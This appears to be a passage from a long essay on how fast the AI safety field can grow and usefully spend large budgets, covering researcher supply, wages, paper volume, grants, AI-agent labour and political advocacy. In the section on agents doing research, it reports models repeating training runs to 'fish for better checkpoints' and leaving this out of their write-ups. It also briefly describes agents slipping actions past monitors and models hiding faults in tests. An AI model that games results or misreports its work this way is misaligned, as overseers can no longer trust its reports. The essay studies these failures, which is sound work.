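*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁,

where *K* is the number of researchers, *I* is the number who enter in a year and *δ* is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 10% leave each year. To reach 2,000 in two years, it needs 600 entrants in the first year and 650 in the second. After that it needs only 200 a year to stay the same size, so more than two-thirds of the openings disappear. If it grows by 100 a year for ten years instead, openings peak at 290 before falling to 200.

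They also assume that disruption rises more than proportionately with the speed of growth, because opening five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of people added that year, adding 1,000 people evenly over two years causes two and a half times as much total disruption as adding them over five.

The NIH took five years to double its budget, while giving to AI safety roughly tripled in one year by Manifund's figures. A crash in AI shares could end this growth as abruptly as Congress ended the NIH's. But the AI safety field can recruit from a far larger machine-learning workforce, so it depends less on its own trainees than biomedicine did. Gradual growth also risks delivering the research too late, so a donor who expects dangerous systems within three years might reasonably accept the disruption that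 rapid growth causes.

### When the money goes into pay

If few additional people can do the work, employers with new money mostly bid against each other for those who can. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US wage data to show that government research spending had this effect. Pay rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was tied to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

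Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a column about the study, said that most of the money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee's correction implies a smaller loss. Correcting an estimate that is 30 to 50% too high lowers it by about a quarter to a third, so most of the effect remains.

How much research a field gets for its money depends on how readily people respond to higher pay. If a 1% rise in pay brings in *ε*% more researchers, doubling the wage bill multiplies their number by

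2^(*ε*/(1 + *ε*)).

With *ε* = 0.5, the field gets 26% more researchers, each paid 59% more. With *ε* = 2, it gets 59% more researchers, each paid 26% more.

Safety organisations employ a tiny part of the machine-learning workforce, so they can probably hire engineers without affecting what engineers earn elsewhere. The pool of experienced safety researchers is much smaller, and Goolsbee's result probably applies to them for a few years. He also found that government money made research more expensive for firms that got none of it. Similarly, a large grant that lets one nonprofit double its salaries could force others to match them. Higher pay reduces the amount of research per dollar rather than its quality, and it might attract stronger entrants.

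The supply of researchers also adjusts over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US agencies. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with estimated returns of 140 to 210%. Large research budgets can therefore be well worth their cost despite the effect on wages, if society can wait for the results.

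### More papers than people can read

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) compared fields of different sizes using 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, sorted into 241 subjects. They argue that scientists with too much to read rely on papers they already know, and that new ideas arriving together compete for attention before any can spread.

Their results fit this account. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. The predicted correlation between the rankings of a field's top 50 papers in consecutive years was 0.25 when the field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

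Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive each paper was. A paper scores above zero if later work tends to cite it without citing the older papers it built on. The last column is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published per year | Share scoring above zero | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
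| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. It increases about fourfold when the field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers, and less than doubles when the field grows from 10,000 to 100,000. On these figures, growth has strongly diminishing returns but doesn't reduce the number of new directions.

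Growth may not have caused the pattern, however. In their supplementary information, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that a young field explores many ideas, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it. They found that size mattered even after accounting for time, but they could not rule out this explanation. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the work is poor, since a careful study that confirms an important safety result would probably score low.

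AI safety could fall in either of the first two rows of the table, depending on how broadly it is defined. A recent count, in which a language model read titles and abstracts, found 744 safety papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* uses a much broader definition and lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies more than 9,000 articles a year worldwide. If the narrow count is closer to what safety researchers need to follow, the field is still at the size where Chu and Evans found new work displacing old work most often.

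Safety researchers share journals, conferences and reviewers with the rest of machine learning. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). ICLR, another conference, has capped authors at 20 submissions each for 2027, partly to curb low-quality papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes a model of how growth in submissions could cause further growth, because overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which gives authors with weak papers more reason to submit them.

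*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found little or no practical change in measured review quality at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, or at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, even though ICLR's submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. These results don't cover the latest surge, with more than 60,000 submissions likely for ICLR 2027.

Citation data are also less discouraging. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the yearly growth in citations with the growth in papers at seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. On average, citations grew faster than papers at all seven, though the advantage shrank over time. This doesn't prove that the papers got better, because a growing field also has more authors citing papers.

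Safety research made up only about 8% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026, so slowing its growth would do little to reduce reviewers' workload.

### Drift towards easy problems

*The Field of AI Alignment* makes the best-known case that safety research has drifted toward easy problems. In its central example, Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces some small results, and keeps his funding. Funders can see Bob's output but cannot easily measure whether it makes anyone safer. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, even though nobody chose that outcome.

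This can happen in a field of any size, but rapid growth could make it worse. A grantmaker who can ask whether each of ten projects matters is more likely to judge them by counting papers when there are seventy. The essay attributes the problem to recruitment from student groups and suggests recruiting people about as skilled as a physics postdoc.

A later reviewer objected that much of what the essay calls drift is sensible prioritisation, and that the essay gets the technical background of MATS participants wrong. Alice may have been right to quit. Her departure is a loss only if she, or someone better prepared, could have made progress with more time.

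Other sciences also neglect promising subjects. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found highly promising human genes that scientists could already study but did not. It lists possible reasons, including junior researchers' career prospects, the availability of grants and how much scientists already knew about other genes. Competition for grants may have had a similar effect after the NIH's budget doubled. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that researchers with poor odds of funding might choose manageable, fashionable topics over big questions, but they offered no measurements.

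Conference papers offer only weak evidence on whether growth has drawn AI safety research away from catastrophic risks. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, nearly half concern interpretability or ways of training models to behave well. Only nine concern control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The small number suggests such a shift, though much control research appears elsewhere. Other changes in the mix of topics suggest the opposite. Robustness to hostile inputs was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Since then, research on deception by AI systems and on tests for dangerous abilities, both directly relevant to catastrophic risks, has grown from almost nothing.

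### Why a lower average may not matter

The average quality of a field's projects can fall while what its funders care about, the total value and the best projects, improves. Suppose a field has 100 projects, of which one is worth 100 points, nine are worth 10 each and ninety are worth 1 each. The total is 280 points and the average is 2.8. Less experienced people then add 300 projects, of which one is worth 150 points, nine are worth 10 each and the other 290 are worth nothing. The average falls to 1.3, but the total rises to 520 and the value of the best project rises from 100 to 150.

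Newcomers also take up other people's time. In this example, the expansion would do more harm than good only if the original researchers lost more than 86% of their output. Without the 150-point project, the newcomers add only 90 points, and a 32% loss would cancel the gain. The case for growth therefore depends on how often newcomers do outstanding work and how much of the best researchers' time they use. The time is easier to control, since an organisation can excuse a few people from supervising and reviewing.

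Attention within AI safety is uneven. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* collected 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and found that a small number received a large share of the citations. But the most cited work may not be the most valuable.

Growth is also safer if people can ignore poor work. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding does little harm if it is published and forgotten, but a great deal if it becomes accepted knowledge. Its example is the belief that stress causes ulcers. In AI safety, an unsound test for deception would waste a few months if nobody used it, but could contribute to a disaster if companies relied on it to approve new models.

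Good work does get harder to find as the literature grows. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a simulation in which each scientist can read 120 papers and cite 40. When the literature grows from 200 papers to 800, the correlation between a paper's quality and its citations falls from 0.95 to 0.74. Scientists still mostly read and cite the best papers, because there are more of them to choose from. But the simulation assumes that scientists can recognise quality, which is hard in a field with few reliable tests.

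### The Manhattan Project

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, takes the American atomic bomb programme as a model for rapid growth. Official interest was weak at first. When British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, the head of the American uranium committee put their report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to press the case. The engineer Vannevar Bush then won President Roosevelt's backing and recruited a handful of senior academics, who brought in the rest of the physicists.

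The essay recommends that safety funders do the same, by approaching established researchers in related subjects and paying whole university groups to change direction. For example, people who study how to verify AI agreements use a framework that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed. The essay reports no public sign that a safety funder had asked either of them to do more.

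Recruiting established groups this way would avoid two of the possible harms, because they bring their own supervisors and their members already know how to do research. But it could make drift worse if a group takes the money and describes its existing work as safety research. The history shows that a government can move many experts to a new problem quickly. However, the essay gives no evidence on how the quality of their work changed, and it draws on a single famous success.

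The bomb's designers also had a clear goal and could check their progress. In December 1942, a reactor in Chicago showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible, and in July 1945 they exploded a test device in the desert. A wrong calculation was likely to conflict with a measurement eventually. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers have to show that something will never happen, and that they can't ethically test a system to failure if failure might be catastrophic. A model may also hide its faults during a test. Rapid expansion is therefore safer for work with a clear specification, such as secure hardware, than for alignment research.

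### Evidence from safety research itself

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI safety research has become better or worse. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the pilot doesn't compare older papers with newer ones, so it can't show a decline. It does suggest that readers have little help in telling which results to ignore.

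AI research as a whole may have become easier to check, although published code helps only if somebody runs it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined documentation practices in 56,800 papers from five leading conferences over a decade and, as its title indicates, found a move towards openness.

Safety's share of the papers accepted at the three main conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, while the conferences still accepted 20 to 30% of submissions. Reviewers evidently see some value in the new work, though they judge whether a paper is good machine learning rather than whether it reduces a danger. Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated field. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Fellowships and grants therefore explain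 only part of the growth, and making them more selective would leave most of it unchanged.

Funders could get better evidence by paying outside researchers to reproduce a random sample of 50 safety papers from 2021 and 50 from 2025. At $50,000 each, this would cost $5 million, about 0.3% of the giving Manifund expected in 2026. The results would show whether errors had become more common, but people would still have to judge whether the papers addressed the right problems.

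## What very large safety budgets could buy

Experienced people are scarce, so a very large budget will achieve the most when spent on things that require few of them. It might pay for computing power, for example, or for AI systems that do safety research.

### Purchases that need few new people

A 2025 list of ideas gives rough prices for what donors could buy if they suddenly had far more money. Its author thought better opportunities were available at the time and meant the list only as a lower bound on how useful extra money could be.

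| Purchase | Rough cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety researchers outside AI companies | $100 million a year | Setting up the infrastructure and the deals with providers |
| Pay to draw 50 top people ($100 million each) and 200 junior people ($10 million each) out of AI companies | $7 billion a year | Loyalty to employers, and too few managers |
| US residence permits for about 100 foreign safety researchers | $100 million, once | Few researchers need one |
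| Three protective masks for every American | $3 billion, once | Helps only against engineered diseases |

More than two-thirds of this money would go to pay. The author doubted that the pay would attract the very best people, who are often loyal to their companies and already rich. Without the pay and the masks, the list comes to about $200 million, half of it for computing.

The safety researchers the author knew outside the companies didn't feel short of computing power, but those inside said they got a lot of value from having plenty of it. The author suspected the outsiders hadn't imagined what they could do with more, which is plausible, since people rarely plan experiments they could never afford. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. $100 million would come to about $200,000 for each of the roughly 500 technical staff McAleese counts outside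 the large developers. That $100 million is also about a ninth of what Anthropic would spend on safety computing in a year if it gave safety 5% of its total computing, as supposed earlier.

Outside researchers would need more than chips to have everything that company researchers have. Large experiments need engineers to keep them running, and some of the most capable models are available only inside the companies. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, for example, came from an internal model, and a donor can't buy access to such a model unless the company agrees to sell that access.

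The list also included paying for AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to do safety research. Almost any sum could be spent this way, but the author set the idea aside because no AI system could do the work at the time. AI systems can now do some of it.

### Resolution's $160 million

In July 2026, a new nonprofit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). By comparison, the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants.

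Resolution plans to work on the mathematical theory of alignment and on careful experiments, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. It says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will buy AI labour and chips for small and medium-sized experiments but will not train large models. It will pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, without matching the shares that AI companies offer. It argues that theory suits automation because researchers have more ways to check a theoretical result than an experiment that only raises a score.

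Only $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million, about a third, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient was evidently confident that a good new group could use $108 million, but less sure about the rest. The condition lets it find out how much Resolution can use before committing more. If Resolution hires slowly, Coefficient can spend the $52 million elsewhere. The base grant also includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money can reach researchers outside Resolution.

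Heavy spending on computing lets the field absorb more money because each person can use more. If the base grant lasted three years and half of it went on staff who cost $600,000 a year each, it would support 30 people. That would be $1.2 million in total spending per person per year, nearly twice what donors gave per person in 2025. But Resolution still needs people, as the condition on hiring shows. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, so at first Resolution moved researchers within the field rather than adding any.

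Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute succeeds, the field will gain experienced researchers without having to train them first, though they will still have to learn which safety problems matter. Coefficient has launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations, and it thinks many potential founders now work at AI companies.

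When Resolution asks for more money, Coefficient will have to judge separately whether its research is good, because hiring success and computing needs show only whether an organisation can spend money.

### Grants of $100 million for automated research

A member of Apollo Research has proposed tying the size of a grant to results. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that because very powerful AI may be close, funders should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year within two or three years. The author thinks higher salaries and faster hiring would help but couldn't absorb that much money in time. The paper therefore calls on funders to promise in advance to pay for AI labour on a very large scale if a team can show that it works.

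The grant would come in stages.

| Stage | AI labour and computing | Salaries and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method could scale | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Extend it | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Run it at full scale | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

Spending on AI labour and computing rises 33-fold between the first stage and the last, while other costs rise fourfold. The last two stages could be a few months apart. Before each increase, the team and the funder agree on what evidence would justify it, usually a graph of safety gained against money spent. The team has to publish its method in enough detail for others to use, and could then help AI companies adopt it. If returns still hadn't fallen at $100 million, a funder might go on to $1 billion.

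One milestone in the proposal is four more points on the graph with little or no fall in returns. This is a demanding test, because logarithmic returns would fail it. Under logarithmic returns, if raising spending from $1 million to $10 million uncovered 30 serious faults in a model, uncovering another 30 would require raising it to $100 million. The cost per fault would rise from $300,000 to $3 million. A funder might still want the second 30 faults found, so it should set the lowest acceptable return in advance rather than insist that returns stay constant.

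The proposal favours work that can be scored clearly. In monitoring, for example, some agents try to slip harmful actions past a monitor while others improve the monitor, and the team counts how many attempts get through. Agents could also test a new model in thousands of realistic situations to see when it misbehaves. The author has a commercial interest in this work, since Apollo is building a monitoring product based on the research.

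The proposal's main weakness is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. One suggested score is the number of distinct misaligned "features" (internal patterns that stand for concepts) found in a model. A reader pointed out that even a well-behaved model may need a feature for recognising terrible behaviour, so a high count might not mean the model is dangerous. Agents with a large budget could also split one fault into fifty slightly different ones. The author accepts that this may happen and would end the programme if it did, but that limits the loss only if someone notices the problem before the largest payment.

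The same reader argued that $100 million was a significant share of all the money for reducing existential risk from AI, so a good score should mean removing a significant share of the risk. The last stage would now take about 6% of the giving Manifund expected in 2026, so the objection is weaker than it was when budgets were smaller. Another reader worried that each team would work alone on its own score, and thought small groups would get further by collaborating openly with universities and companies.

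### What AI labour costs

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how much AI its own researchers use. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. If all 1,100 people in McAleese's count used as much, the bill would be

1,100 × 250 × $2,400 = $660 million a year,

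or about $360 million for the 600 technical staff alone. The larger sum is more than a third of the giving expected in 2026, so donors could pay it, but only by making AI labour one of the field's main expenses.

This estimate will go out of date quickly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI get through as much as $23,000 a day. Emberson describes the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Three more doublings would take the median to $19,200 a day and the bill for 1,100 people to about $5.3 billion a year. Growth that fast can't last long. OpenAI also doesn't pay its own list prices, so its researchers have less reason to economise than a nonprofit's would.

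A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of what the money buys. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent of 101 would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents raise each person's output by two-thirds. In a field of 1,100 people, that is like adding about 730 more, at a cost of roughly $900,000 each.

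On these figures, AI labour is no cheaper than hiring, but a team can buy it immediately, while 730 more researchers would need years of training and several hundred mentors. However, the survey answers were guesses by people at one company, and agents may be better suited to that company's work than to safety research.

### What agents can do unaided

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. In March, the figure was 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better task selection may explain part of the improvement. Success rates ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

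The time saved at a 46% success rate depends on how long it takes to check whether the agents succeeded. Suppose a researcher gives them ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, and failed attempts are worthless. At 46%, the agents do 13.8 hours of useful work. If checking takes ten minutes per task, the researcher saves about 12 hours. If it takes an hour per task, the researcher saves only 3.8 hours. With hour-long checks at March's success rate, the researcher would have lost 3.1 hours by delegating.

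Whole research projects are harder for AI models than tasks that take a few hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new way of training a model. It compared their results with a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after correcting for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

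Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their internal reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

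Newer models did better, but they probably knew the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without acknowledging the source, and still fell short of the original. The test covers only one problem, in general AI research rather than safety. It is good evidence against handing whole projects to these agents without supervision, but weak evidence about next year's agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

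Agents have done much better on one safety problem with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap recovered,

(*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

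where *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* is what the strong model scores when trained on correct answers, and *a* is what it scores after learning from the weak teacher. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70%.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000, or $22 for each of the 800 hours they worked. That was perhaps seven times as many hours as the humans had, but people could hardly have worked for $22 an hour. The winning method raised the score on two small models, but the gains vanished when Anthropic tried it on a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

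In a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to behave better, for example by being less deceptive or harder to talk into breaking their rules. Public tests already existed for many of the faults the agents worked on, so they could check whether a fix had worked. The results suggested that the agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers. If that holds up, money could buy this kind of safety work without taking time from the field's scarce mentors.

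### Research that is hard to check

Anthropic chose the teacher problem partly because its results can be scored, which Anthropic notes is not true of most alignment research today. For example, a researcher can't look up whether a model might deceive people in a situation nobody has thought of, or whether a safety argument has left something out.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis (2026) argues that this could make automated research dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Companies might combine many plausible results into a convincing but wrong case that a system is safe, then release it. People make mistakes on such problems too, but Bowkis gives several reasons to expect agents to do worse.

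Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. If 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 10 through. If training cuts the errors to 20, but those are so subtle that the reviewer catches only 10% of them, 18 get through. That is nearly twice as many undetected errors as before, even though the total number of errors fell by 80%.

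Agents may also share the same mistakes, because they have the same training data or are copies of one model. If five independent teams each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, all five would approve it about once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot could all approve it in nearly 10% of cases. A funder who pays for five automated reviews may therefore get little more protection than one would give. Agents may also make errors unlike human ones, or produce arguments too difficult for people to follow.

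Mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because a computer can check each step, which is one reason Resolution wants to automate theory. But a computer can't confirm that a theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system, and not every proof is written in a form it can check. The day after OpenAI released its October mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

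Bowkis concludes that developers have to train agents to do hard-to-check work reliably. The proposal for $100 million grants includes exploratory work on this, and its author calls automated conceptual research "the holy grail". At the time of the proposal, models seemed to aim for some answer rather than a good one. Progress on this problem might also help companies build more capable systems, so the author asks grantees to be careful about what they publish and willing to stop.

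Capabilities research usually has clearer scores than safety research, so agents may speed it up more. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If agents double the speed of capabilities research but speed up hard-to-check safety research by only a fifth, safety falls further behind even when both have all the AI labour they can use. More money for agents would then help mostly with the easier part of the safety problem.

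### Counting a field that runs on AI labour

If agents do most of the research, the number of people will be a poor measure of how much safety work gets done. Two groups of 20 people have the same headcount, even if one also spends $12 million a year on agents. 80,000 Hours' scoring system uses a figure of about $100,000 per worker, so 1,100 people would count as $110 million. If those people used agents at OpenAI's median rate, the AI labour alone would cost six times that.

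Comparing safety with capabilities work by headcount, as in the old ratio of one safety researcher to 300 others, assumes that a person on either side does roughly the same amount of work. With agents, the balance depends more on how much computing power each side gets, which Gan's model of an AI company also tracks.

Counting money or computing power would be better, but both can mislead. For each researcher at OpenAI, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, eleven times as much as before. The Rundown AI notes that running time is a poor guide to quality, and some of the researchers interviewed complained of "AI slop". Counting money would instead understate the amount of research if prices fell. If AI labour became half as expensive, the same budget would buy twice as much research.

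People remain important for whatever the agents can't do. If agents can take over a fraction *f* of the work and do it *k* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

With *f* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, output increases by a factor of about 3.6. Even if the agents were instant and free, output could rise only fivefold, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth of the work at their old speed. At that point, spending more on agents would add nothing, but doubling the number of people able to do that fifth would double the field's output.

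Comments from OpenAI's researchers suggest what that work might be. They criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra. But they also said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. For now, the number of people who can choose good questions and recognise a wrong answer would be a better measure of the field's capacity than its total headcount.

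## Whether the shortage is research or political influence

Safety research lowers the danger only if AI companies or governments act on it. Some people in the field think it already has good ideas that no one has put into practice. They see the field's mix of work as a bigger problem than its size, and think additional money should go to persuading the people who could adopt those ideas.

### The case for political will

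In mid-2026, the head of a think tank that briefs European and international officials argued that the current bottleneck is political will rather than research. He told readers to discount his view because he was recommending the kind of work his own organisation does.

Part of his evidence is that companies leave known precautions unused. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%, so Anthropic could gain 24 points by copying others. No company has earned the remaining 41 points, and the rating alone doesn't show whether companies lack the will or the methods. Governments are slow too. Specialists have long recommended that firms selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the US government's own AI plan mentions the idea,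 but screening still isn't mandatory.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He first estimated that the risk would be 7% under a strong international agreement that slowed development. He now estimates 19%, which is still 58% lower than without the agreement. But part of this reduction comes from giving researchers time to finish and apply their work, so the agreement would reduce the risk less without the research.

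Few politicians discuss these risks. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly mentioned artificial general intelligence or the loss of human control over AI. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control and fewer than 1% described a danger to humanity's existence. However, the number in Congress has been doubling about every five and a half months. At that pace, a third of Congress would have mentioned these topics within a year, though mentioning them is much easier than passing a law.

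A small effort can sometimes get a legislature's attention. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI approached members of Canada's parliament, a cross-party group of them signed a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* argues that awareness is the bottleneck, and the group campaigns only on extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). The Canadian case is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen by people who favour such work, and hearings don't bind any company.

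### Researchers, advocates and the people who fund them

In 2025, the director of a Washington advocacy group estimated that American work on AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He also listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail. He had an interest in the question because Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his group.

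The think tank head would like one advocate per researcher, or even three. Reaching one per researcher by hiring alone would take about 147 more advocates. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost $44 million a year, a little over 2% of the giving that Manifund expected in 2026. Funders could therefore correct the balance cheaply if they could find the advocates, who are as scarce as the field's other experienced generalists.

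The director thinks funders favour research because most of them used to do it. He went through LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies at five large AI safety funders and arrived at 19 academic-style researchers and 5 advocates, almost four to one. Neither total is a simple count of people. Only one person clearly met his standard for an advocate, which required several years of full-time work in politics or government. He counted five borderline cases as half an advocate each, and ten people with about a year of political experience as 15% of an advocate each:

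1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5.

He also found 15 people with mainly research backgrounds. He counted each borderline case as half a person, and did the same for three people from the group with a year of political experience, which brought the total to 19.

The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are classified, some of which were posts that Longview Philanthropy had not yet filled. It would be about two to one if all five were advocates and nearly nine to one if all five were researchers. He also counted some recent graduates as researchers and didn't count policy research at a Washington think tank as advocacy. Researchers outnumber advocates on any of these weightings, at least as of mid-2025, but the count can't show that this is why funders choose research.

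Tax law is another possible reason. It limits lobbying by US charities and bars them from election campaigns, so even a foundation staffed by former politicians would find research easier to fund. Coefficient Giving also had a strategic reason. According to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Luke Muehlhauser did not know in 2020 whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. The funder therefore concentrated on academic research. By 2023, Muehlhauser tentatively supported some specific policies.

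In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser also argued that most concrete progress, including export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He regards public argument as a small, though possibly necessary, part of the work. This is a reason to fund officials' advisers and people who draft rules before advertisements. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens's review of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, found that advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies adopted were neglected. The two views are compatible if the missing advocates are mostly people who would work quietly with governments.

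### Whether campaigns can absorb billions

The Counterfactual, a blog, goes further, arguing that research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Media and politics can, it says, because film studios, advertising agencies and campaign staff already exist. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million, a blockbuster such as *Barbie* costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion.

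Public interest has room to grow. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. But the prices only show how quickly a campaign can spend money, not how much the last million dollars would achieve.

The blog gives the example of *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, which opened in 786 American cinemas and took $713,480 in total from roughly 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. The blog concludes that the field should make films for streaming services. That may be right, but donors can pay for production and advertising and still fail to attract an audience.

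### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides had a chance to try large-scale political spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The safety total in the table comes from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The figures for the two main super PAC networks come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and *Leading the Future*.

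| Spender | Position | Spent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups and individual donors | For regulation | $48 million | Candidates of both parties, to mid-October |
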